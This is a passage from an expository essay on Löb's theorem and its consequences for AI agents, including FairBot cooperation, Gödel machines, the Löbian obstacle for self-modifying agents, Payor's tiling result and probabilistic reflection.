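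They also consider systems that only have to be roughly right about probabilities. If such a system outputs "halts" for a program with probability p, that program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They construct a program that estimates p by running the system on the program's own text many times. The program loops forever if p seems to be above one half, and halts otherwise. A system that meets the condition and always finishes can never output "halts" for this program, although the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

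All the comparisons between people and an accurate system depend heavily on the definition of trust. Without it, a person has proved only that K always halts if A is accurate. A may be able to prove this too, but the task doesn't allow a conditional answer. The definition lets people conclude that K always halts without showing that A is accurate. If they are mistaken about A, that conclusion may be false.

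Another AI that also assumed A is accurate could certify K by the same proof. So the difference the theorem establishes is between a system and anyone who trusts it, whether a person or a machine. A can't use this assumption about itself, because it would then certify K and be wrong. We could train a new version of A to recognise K, but as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, the same construction would produce a new program that defeats the new version.

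Few users, if any, would plausibly want any of this done. K is built only to contradict A, and the planning and network problems use the same construction. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system they are about may not be far-fetched once AI is good at many things. Programs that call an AI are common, but most use its answer and aren't designed to make it false.

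The closest everyday example may be a public traffic forecast. If the forecast is that a road will be clear, drivers choose that road and it fills up. People would like a reliable forecast of this kind, but a human forecaster has the same problem as a machine.

### What a machine would lack

If Lucas were right, every consistent machine that includes basic arithmetic would have a Gödel sentence that people could assert and the machine could not. This would matter to someone who needed that sentence, but doctors, engineers and delivery companies don't need it, and almost nobody does even in mathematics, where AI systems already help with open problems.

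Lucas accepted that people can build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to do it better than a human. He denied only that one machine could simulate all such behaviour. So his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any job that people do. If someone needed the Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove, they could add it to the machine as an axiom.

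## Löb's theorem and trust in one's own proofs

Adding an axiom lets a machine prove a particular truth that it could not prove before. A general assurance that whatever the machine proves is true might also be useful, but by Löb's theorem the machine cannot get this from the theory in which it does its proofs.

Suppose an AI does all its reasoning in a theory T and keeps a list of everything it has proved, but deletes the proofs to save space. Later it finds "this pump is safe at 5 bar" on the list. To rely on that entry directly, it has to infer "the pump is safe" from "T proves that the pump is safe". If P is the statement about the pump and □P means that T proves P, this step is the reflection principle □P → P, which T proves only if it also proves P. So the AI can justify the step by proving again that the pump is safe, but then it no longer needs the list.

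Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "T does not prove G". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Henkin asked in 1952 whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". The answer is hard to guess, because H could be provable and true or unprovable and false. Half of the equivalence is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

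### The proof

The proof uses three conditions on □, which hold for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories:

1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite text, and the steps of checking it amount to a proof that it exists.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If we put a proof of "if A, then B" together with a proof of A, we get a proof of B.
3. T proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, now as a statement that T itself proves.

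The third is the hardest to prove. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the proof for Peano arithmetic takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The method that produced G also produces a sentence ψ for which T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P. In words, ψ amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". The textbook compares it to Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume that this sentence is true, it follows that Santa Claus exists. But that is exactly what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because no formula of arithmetic can express truth for all arithmetical statements. A formula can express provability, though, and the assumption that T proves □P → P is enough to make a similar argument work:

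| Line | T proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → P) | If ψ is true and has a proof, then P | Half of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | Line 1 has a proof | Line 1, condition 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → P) | If ψ has a proof, so does "if ψ has a proof, then P" | Line 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | If ψ has a proof, and "ψ has a proof" has one too, then P has a proof | Line 3, condition 2 |
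| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | If ψ has a proof, then "ψ has a proof" has one too | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □P | If ψ has a proof, so does P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → P | If ψ has a proof, then P | Line 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | ψ | ψ is true | Line 7, other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □ψ | ψ has a proof | Line 8, condition 1 |
| 10 | P | P is true | Lines 7 and 9 |

It makes no difference to the proof what P is about, or whether P is true.

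The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we choose a falsehood for P. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses 2 + 2 = 5. If T proves that it is consistent, it proves "T does not prove 2 + 2 = 5". This is equivalent to "if T proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", since denying a statement is the same as asserting that it implies something false. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 2 + 2 = 5, so T is inconsistent.

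Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add "not P" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove P. But T fails to prove P exactly when adding "not P" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. It must therefore be inconsistent, so T proves P.

### Why another axiom doesn't settle the matter

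Löb's theorem applies to ordinary statements like the one about the pump, and even to simple arithmetic mistakes. No consistent theory proves "if this theory proves that 17 × 23 = 401, then 17 × 23 = 401", because it would then also prove that 17 × 23 = 401, contradicting its proof that 17 × 23 = 391.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example. People who don't know whether the hypothesis is true may still find it obvious that if T proves it, it is true. But if T proved this conditional, T would also prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, T would then have proved a falsehood.

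If T is sound, every reflection principle for T is true, so the ones that T doesn't prove are unprovable truths. An AI that needs another unprovable truth, such as Goodstein's theorem, can add it as an axiom and continue. But an AI that adds □P → P for every P now works in a larger theory, T\*. The new axioms let it rely on everything it proved in T, but they don't cover proofs that exist only in T\*, and the next statement on its list may have only such a proof.

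An AI needs reflection when it has to rely on proofs it cannot see. It may have deleted them, another machine may hold them, or a successor may not have found them yet. If the AI can see a complete proof, it does not need reflection, because the last line of the proof is the statement itself.

### What a theory can prove about proofs

By condition 1, a theory can verify any proof that someone actually produces, however long. If the AI had kept its proof about the pump, it could have rechecked the proof line by line.

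A theory can also prove reflection principles for sufficiently weaker theories. ZFC proves, for every arithmetical statement P, that if Peano arithmetic proves P, then P is true. Peano arithmetic proves the same about Robinson arithmetic. So an AI that reasons in ZFC can keep a list of arithmetical statements it has proved in Peano arithmetic, delete the proofs, and rely on every entry, but it can't add its other ZFC results to that list.

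A theory can be stronger than T and still not prove all the reflection principles for T. An example is T1, which is T with the added axiom that T is consistent. Suppose T1 proves the reflection principle "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". Since T1 has the axiom that T is consistent, it also proves that T does not prove its own inconsistency. This means that adding the axiom to T causes no contradiction, so T1 proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T1 can do this only if it is inconsistent. A consistent T1 therefore does not prove this reflection principle.

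### Asserting soundness without a contradiction

Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* that the theorem shows a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". This is correct if "its own" refers to the system that includes the assertion. Adding to a system T the assertion that T is sound need not cause a contradiction, although many people take the statement to mean that it must.

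An example is T\*, which we get by adding □P → P to T for every sentence P, where □ still refers to proofs in T without the new axioms. If T is sound, the new axioms are all true, so T\* is also sound and therefore consistent. The new axioms express only the soundness of T, not that of T\*.

The logician Aatu Koskensilta describes the contrasting case in *Why do the Sequences say that Löb's Theorem shows that a...*, a forum thread about Yudkowsky's sentence (the Sequences are a collection of his essays). Gödel's method gives a sentence A equivalent to "Peano arithmetic with A as an extra axiom is consistent". If we add A, the new theory proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. A is therefore false, and Peano arithmetic can refute it. Adding the similar axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" does not cause this contradiction, because that axiom is about Peano arithmetic without the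 new axiom.

Yudkowsky adds a puzzle that depends on the same distinction. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □C → C, it proves C. So (□C → C) → C seems true for every C. But if T doesn't prove C, then □C is false, so □C → C is true, and C follows. Every statement T doesn't prove would then be true, including 2 = 1.

The mistake is to treat □C → C as an assumption when the theorem requires T to prove it. If we put C for P in the table above and only assume □C → C, we can still derive line 8, which is ψ. Line 9 says that T proves ψ, but we derived ψ from T together with the assumption, so condition 1 doesn't apply. T\* stays consistent for the same reason, because its new axioms refer to proofs in T. If they referred to proofs in T\* instead, line 9 would follow, and T\* would prove every statement.

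### Proofs of limited length

Real machines can only handle proofs up to some length, and for any one limit the problem disappears. Suppose the AI knows that every proof it deleted had at most n symbols. A program could check every text of up to n symbols. If one of them is a proof of P, then T proves P. If none is, the record of the search amounts to a proof in T that P has no proof that short. In both cases, T proves "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P".

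The search would take far too long, but Pudlák's result on proving consistency up to a given length, applied to T with "not P" as an extra axiom, should give a shorter proof of this assurance, with length at most proportional to n. That is still about as long as the proofs the AI wants to rely on, so it might be just as quick to prove again that the pump is safe.

A single argument that works for every limit would be more useful. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem about such arguments. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose T proves, in one general proof, that for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

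The proof follows the same lines as the table, with a limit on the length of the proof at each □. A proof about a particular k has to contain k, which takes about log k binary digits, so even k = 10^100 needs only 333 digits. The rest of the length depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T has to describe and check it. Critch expects this growth to be at most proportional to the proof's original length in well-designed proof systems. In that case f only has to grow faster than every constant multiple of log k, and all the steps fit within the limits once k is large enough. He proves that this threshold exists but doesn't calculate it.

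To apply this to the pump, let p(k) be "the controller that can search proofs of up to k characters never damages the pump". The designers want a general guarantee that any controller that can find a proof of its own safety within its limit really is safe. If T proved this for every k, it would also prove that all controllers above the threshold are safe. If any of those controllers damaged the pump, T would have proved a falsehood. A sound theory can therefore give the general guarantee only if all controllers with sufficiently large limits are safe anyway. Limiting the proof search does allow a guarantee for a particular limit, though proving it takes extra resources.

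### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also makes some things possible. Patrick LaVictoire, quoted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. Similar self-reference arises when two programs reason about each other.

Critch uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

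In Critch's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, so we might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either predicted mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

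In fact both programs cooperate if k is large enough:

1. Let p(k) be "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy".
2. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This follows from the program's code for every k, and T can prove it.
3. This is the assumption of Critch's theorem, with f(k) = k. So T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.
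4. Both programs stop after a finite number of steps. If p(k) were false, T could refute it by checking their runs, so if T is consistent, p(k) is true.

Here, the programmer makes □p(k) → p(k) true by writing a program that cooperates once it finds the proof, whereas in the pump example nobody could prove that a proof of safety would make the controller safe.

FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof in T that its opponent cooperates too, so if T is consistent, no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. Critch gives this answer to the objection that a FairBot in another room should print "defect" at the last moment, since this can't affect what its opponent prints.

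In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so changing a comment in one copy makes both defect. Critch's result also covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches long enough to allow for the length of the other's code. Earlier versions of this result, by Mihály Bárász and others in 2014, used programs that no computer could run because they had no limit on the length of proofs. According to the wiki entry *Löb's theorem*, a similar result called Payor's lemma may also allow a version with probabilities.

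FairBot is not an ideal player, because it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. A FairBot that tried every text of k characters would never finish in practice, so it would need a much better way to find proofs.

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. If it plays a copy of itself and k is large enough, both copies defect, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". This happens even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot, because it cooperates when its search fails.

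## Self-modifying agents that require proof

FairBot searches for a proof about its opponent's next move. An AI could similarly search for proofs about its own replacement, and install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is an improvement. This seems a safe way to let an AI change itself, and Hibbard notes that the proofs could in principle cover ethical conditions too. But because of Löb's theorem, such an AI would have trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

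### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side: a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's whole initial program, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine does over its lifetime. The axioms also include the rules of probability, so the machine can prove which of two options has the higher expected utility without knowing what will happen. It can also read part of its memory and add what it finds there as a theorem, so its proofs can use observations.

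The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that switching to it at a certain time has higher expected utility than continuing with the old program. When it finds both, it checks that there is still time to switch, waits until that time and hands control to the new code. The new code may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If the new hardware is twice as fast, the machine can do as much computation in the remaining 90 years as it could in 180 years on the old hardware.

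Keeping the old program includes continuing to search for other rewrites, so a proof that switching now is better also covers every alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, each rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that it has higher utility than waiting for another one. He also says that later rewrites need no separate safeguard, because the utility of switching already depends on everything the new program will do.

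The main limit, which he stated himself, is that, because of incompleteness, even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. One can construct environments in which it never proves that any rewrite is useful. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass over improvements whose proofs it can't find within those limits.

Schmidhuber thinks we shouldn't worry about improvements that can't be proved useful, because people can't do much about them either. That is doubtful, since people often adopt a change because it did well in tests. A Gödel machine's problem solver can learn from experience in this way, but the machine can't rewrite itself without a proof.

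The search for proofs is also very slow at first. It tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are ten possible instructions, a program with 20 instructions gets about one step in 10^20. If that program would find a useful proof in a million steps running alone, the whole search takes about 10^26 steps, or about three years on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second. The machine can replace this search with a faster one, but it first has to use the slow one to prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

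### An agent that refuses its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the logic of such approvals in a 2013 MIRI paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to the announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a tiling agent approves the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which creates a repeating pattern. In the paper's model, an agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action achieves its goal. Building a successor is an action, so T must prove that building it achieves the goal.

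Suppose an agent A runs a greenhouse with the goal of keeping the temperature above zero. Every evening it chooses the settings for the heater and the windows. A can prove that full heat always keeps frost out, but full heat wastes fuel. So A chooses a setting that uses less fuel if it finds a proof in T that this setting will keep frost out that night, and otherwise it uses full heat. Now somebody offers to hand the greenhouse over to B, an exact copy of A on a newer computer.

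Let S be the statement "with the windows open and −10 °C outside, the greenhouse stays above zero all night". A tries to prove that B is safe:

1. A reads B's program. T proves that B will use either full heat or a setting for which T has a proof that it keeps frost out.
2. So on a night at −10 °C, B will open the windows only if T proves S.
3. To conclude that B won't let the frost in this way, A needs "if T proves S, then S is true". This is the reflection principle for S.
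4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle only if it proves S.
5. S is false, so if T is sound, it does not prove S. A therefore cannot complete its proof, and it refuses to hand over to B.

A can easily work out that S is false by running its model of the greenhouse, but it cannot prove that B will never find a proof of S. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that T has no proof of S would also prove that T is consistent.

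If T is sound, B is safe, because every setting it uses keeps frost out. Unlike D in the hospital example, B wasn't designed to defeat a verifier, and A's refusal isn't due to any difficulty in analysing B's code. We might accept a verifier that rejects some safe but peculiar programs, but B is the most ordinary successor possible, with the same program and goal as A.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle. Trust here means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. A could avoid the obstacle if it could predict every proof B would find, because it could then check each one without needing the reflection principle. But an AI usually builds a better successor to find things it can't find itself. Limiting the length of B's proofs would help in principle, but as with the pump, a proof that covers every proof up to the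 limit may be about as long as the limit itself.

### The same obstacle with probabilities

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents need proof that an action achieves the goal, while a Gödel machine only needs proof about expected utility. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that this weaker requirement does not remove the obstacle. The agent in the paper has a fallback action and an unreliable component, the suggester, which proposes another action with a proof in T that the proposed action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback.

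Suppose this agent considers rewriting itself into a similar agent, which will face a cold night with probability 0.3 and a mild one with probability 0.7. The new agent's fallback has utility 0.6 on a cold night and 0.9 on a mild one, so its expected utility is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the old agent's own fallback has utility 0.8, the rewrite is worthwhile as long as the new agent never does worse than its fallback.

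The new agent departs from its fallback only if T proves that the other action is at least as good. The old agent must infer from the existence of such a proof that the other action really is at least as good, which again requires reflection. By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection principle for every action only if it proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. The fallback would then be the worst action available, which nobody would deliberately choose as a fallback.

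Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines meet the same obstacle. If the new code is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, it will base its later rewrites on proofs from those axioms. Schmidhuber is right that the comparison accounts for these rewrites, but this is also why it is so hard to prove. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms.

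The same gap limits what the machine can prove about carrying on with its old program. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" that some arbitrary rewrite was an improvement, and that rewrite might by luck be the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite it has found is better than carrying on. A rewrite that provably earns the highest possible reward seems to be an exception. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine only has to keep pressing a lever, and it may well be able to prove that it should start at once.

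### A button that nobody presses

Adding an axiom stating that the agents' theory, including the new axiom, is sound would not solve these problems, because it would make the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong in practice with an example they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent's goal is to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. Every minute it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, the same program faces the same choice a minute later. The agent reasons that if it waits, then in the next minute it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. If it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button gets pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait. But the same argument applies every minute, so the agent always waits and never presses the button.

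This argument doesn't depend much on formal logic. It only requires that the agent trust its later self's reasoning enough. An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom can't reason this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a real mistake, and a good repair has to let A trust B about frost without letting an agent put off pressing the button forever.

### A tower of theories

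A theory can prove reflection principles for a suitable weaker theory, so the simplest fix is to make each successor use a weaker one. Let T0 be ZFC, let T1 be T0 with all the reflection principles for T0 as extra axioms, let T2 be T1 with all those for T1, and so on. According to Fallenstein and Soares, all of these theories are consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add an axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists.

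An agent that uses T1,000 can approve a successor that uses T999, because T1,000 proves that whatever T999 proves is true, including what it proves about further successors. The next agent can approve one that uses T998, and after 1,000 rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't approve another rewrite in the same way. The tower lasts almost three years at one rewrite a day and less than 17 minutes at one a second. Fallenstein and Soares also treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical agent, so an agent may use up levels without changing.

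The agents lose very little mathematics as they move to lower levels, because even the lowest level includes ZFC. Running out of levels is not a serious problem either, because defining T10^63 takes hardly more text than defining T1,000, and 10^63 levels would be enough for a rewrite at every one of the shortest time steps in Hibbard's trillion years.

The repair is unsatisfying mainly because it ranks the agents. Two agents that both use T500 can't rely on each other's unseen proofs, even if the agents are identical. An agent at level 500 can't approve a successor at level 501, although its designers, like anyone who accepts the whole tower, have good reason to trust both.

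### Repairs without a countdown

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets all the agents use the same theory. It replaces the fixed level with an unspecified whole number, κ. The theory has an axiom that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1.

This axiom is harmless, although it resembles the one that makes a theory inconsistent. If κ is 0, the axiom has no content. If κ is 1, it relies only on the theory being sound when κ is 0, and if κ is 2, it relies only on the theory being sound when κ is 1. By induction, the theory is sound whatever number κ stands for.

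In the greenhouse, A now has to prove that its choice will keep frost out for the next κ nights. Suppose A uses full heat tonight and hands control to B tomorrow. B either keeps full heat on permanently or acts on a proof that its choice will keep frost out for κ nights, starting tomorrow. By the axiom, B's choice will keep frost out for at least κ − 1 nights. Adding tonight makes at least κ nights, so A can approve B, and B can approve its own successor by the same argument.

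This method gives a weaker guarantee. Since κ can be any number, we can see from outside that frost never gets in, but the agents can't prove this themselves because all their proofs concern κ nights. The method also works only if the goal still makes sense with one night fewer.

Fallenstein and Soares consider another of Fallenstein's constructions more promising than the tower. It is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which T0 proves a form of reflection for T1, T1 for T2, and so on. Each agent's successor uses the next higher-numbered theory, so the agents never run out of successors. An agent can trust its successor only about universal claims, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". For these claims, knowing that the successor's theory is consistent is enough, because a consistent theory of this kind never proves a universal claim that has a counterexample.

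This restriction still allows some claims about expected utility, because those claims are universal too. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before, so no plan can earn more than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The claim that a plan earns at least 1.5 in total means that at every step, the reward so far plus the most that the remaining steps could add is at least 1.5. If the first three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, the plan has earned 1 and can add at most 0.25, which refutes the claim. "Someone will eventually press the button" is an existential claim, so the agents can't trust each other about it and therefore avoid the procrastination paradox.

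In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a reflection principle into HOL4, a proof-checking program like Coq. They assumed an axiom about large infinite sets and used it to construct a model of HOL4's logic within that logic. Anything the logic proves without the axiom is true in this model, and they showed how to ensure that a statement has the same meaning inside the model and outside it. With an infinite series of such axioms, the method extends to chains of successors. A computer can now check the reasoning behind this kind of trust in detail, but people have to accept axioms that the original logic can't prove.

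Kumar later worked on AI safety at DeepMind. He said in an interview with Creighton (2019), published in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, that what counts as safe depends on the values of an AI's users and beneficiaries. Those values hardly affect the logical problem, because A cannot approve B even when the goal is as simple as keeping out frost.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contains a more cautious proposal, in which the second agent, B, can search for proofs but cannot act. B would pass its proofs to A, which would check each one before changing the heating. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code. A doesn't need to trust B's reasoning in general, but A has to stay in charge and can change the heating only as fast as it can check proofs.

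One can also change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two new ones that don't. Löb's theorem follows from the three conditions on □ and a self-referential sentence, so a logic that keeps the reflection principle has to give up or restrict something else. Such a restriction may be reasonable for belief, since people don't believe every consequence of their beliefs. Changing the logic does not help an agent that acts on proofs in ZFC, because "ZFC proves" satisfies all three conditions.

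### Payor's change of definition

James Payor, for whom Payor's lemma is named, suggested a simpler approach in *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025). He starts from an existing puzzle in which a program is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose code it receives, as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but all later successors must accept the chocolate too.

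Payor defines a program as good if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, all the programs accept the chocolate. His first attempt, Bot, accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good. If T is sound, Bot is good, but it doesn't accept a copy of itself:

1. Bot is good only if every successor it accepts is good.
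2. So to prove that Bot is good, T has to prove, for every program Y, "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
3. Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. T proves that Y is not good, so it would also have to prove that T never proves that Y is good.
4. T would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.

Payor then changes the definition and calls a program "vetted" if it accepts the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is vetted. The definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", so Gödel's method turns it into a proper statement of arithmetic. The new Bot accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor if T proves that it is vetted.

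T can easily prove that the new Bot is vetted, because the new Bot accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only if T proves that the successor is vetted, as the definition requires. So the new Bot accepts a copy of itself. In Payor's view, the first attempt fails because one proof of a fixed length would have to guarantee that all future proofs, of any length, are right. The new proof shows only that whenever there is a successor, there will be a proof about that particular successor.

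If T is sound, this ensures that every program in a chain accepts the chocolate. The first program accepts it, and T proves that the second is vetted. Since T is sound, the second really is vetted, so it accepts the chocolate too, and the same reasoning applies to each later program. But T can't prove its own soundness, so the new Bot still can't prove that all its successors will accept the chocolate. Payor acknowledges that he has made the agent's task easier without giving it trust in its own theory.

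The new Bot accepts the old Bot and every successor that the old Bot accepts, so it isn't limited to exact copies. A commenter suspected that the self-referential definition had many solutions, and that programs based on different ones would reject each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because all the solutions are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

However, the new Bot rejects a program that accepts a successor if T proves *that T proves* that the successor is vetted. If T is sound, this program is just as safe. To vet it, T would need to infer "T proves it" from "T proves that T proves it", which again requires reflection.

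Payor calls his method brittle. It works because he could insert another "T proves" just before the successor's search for a proof, and there may be no such place in less tidy situations. He would like a general theory of trust that implies this change, so that nobody has to design it by hand. He also can't clearly explain why a separate proof for each case avoids the problem from Löb's theorem when a single proof for all cases does not. He credits someone who suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

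Whether the method works also depends on the kind of goal. Every program in the chain has to accept the chocolate, but only one of them has to press a button. Suppose we adapt the definition and call a program vetted if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves is vetted. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself is then vetted if and only if T proves that it is vetted. This is Henkin's sentence, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the program is vetted. An agent using this definition would accept the program as its successor, and no program would ever press the button.

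## Probabilistic belief in place of proof

Payor's Bot accepts a successor only on the basis of a proof. Even Fallenstein and Soares's agent, which weighed a cold night against a mild one, used probabilities only for the weather and relied on proofs for anything mathematical. An agent could also assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what its successor's program will do. It could then hand over the greenhouse if B very probably keeps the frost out, and Löb's theorem, which is about proofs, might no longer prevent the handover. The agent would be acting under logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not worked out.

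### A sentence about its own probability

Self-reference causes problems for probabilities as well. Gödel's method gives a sentence χ that is true exactly when the agent assigns χ a probability below 0.5. If the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly, it can't consistently assign any probability to χ. If it assigns a value below 0.5, it knows it has done so, so it is certain that χ is true and should have assigned 1. If it assigns 0.5 or more, it is certain that χ is false and should have assigned 0.

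In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way around this by no longer requiring the agent to know its own probabilities exactly. Under their principle, if the probability of a statement lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. In symbols, if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1. The value 0.5 now works for χ. The agent is certain that its probability for χ is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5. But it gives only a 50% chance to χ itself, which states that this probability is below 0.5.

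They proved that some coherent assignment satisfies this principle for every statement at once. An assignment is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to every theorem of the agent's theory. For each coherent assignment, the proof considers all the assignments that describe it correctly to within any margin. A fixed-point theorem then shows that at least one assignment describes itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic can express arithmetical truth. The agent's language still cannot express its own truth, but it can express probability to within any margin above zero.

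The result shows that such an assignment exists, but no program can compute a coherent assignment, even roughly. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to within 0.1. We could then take any program, calculate the probability that it halts with the answer yes, and output "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. If the program halts with either answer, the theory proves which one, so the probability is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This would give us a program for consistent guessing, which Rosser's theorem shows to be impossible. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives a version that a program can approach through a series of guesses. The guesses for each statement eventually settle down, but the program can't tell when they have.

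It was also unclear whether the result would help with self-modification. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the 2013 work, says that nobody had yet worked out whether it removes the Löbian obstacle. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that part of the old problem remains. The assignment may be coherent and satisfy the principle, but it must give probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies a certain form of the principle, much like a consistent theory that cannot prove its own consistency. Stating the principle for expected values avoids this problem, because there is an assignment that satisfies this version and gives probability 1 to the statement that it does.

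*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's work on truth. It gives some self-referential sentences a range of probabilities rather than a single value, and the range can be as wide as 0 to 1. This avoids the contradiction, but a range that wide gives an agent no basis for a decision.

### A market in mathematical statements

Coherence is also an unreasonable standard for any reasoner with limited time. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But somebody who hasn't calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

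*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described a method that a program can carry out, though it becomes coherent only in the limit. The method treats probabilities as prices. Every day the reasoner publishes a price for each statement, and a share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process lists theorems of some theory, for example all those with proofs of at most n characters by day n. The traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, and their computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

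A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50. By day 100 it holds shares worth $100 that cost $50, and its profit grows by 50 cents each day after that. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

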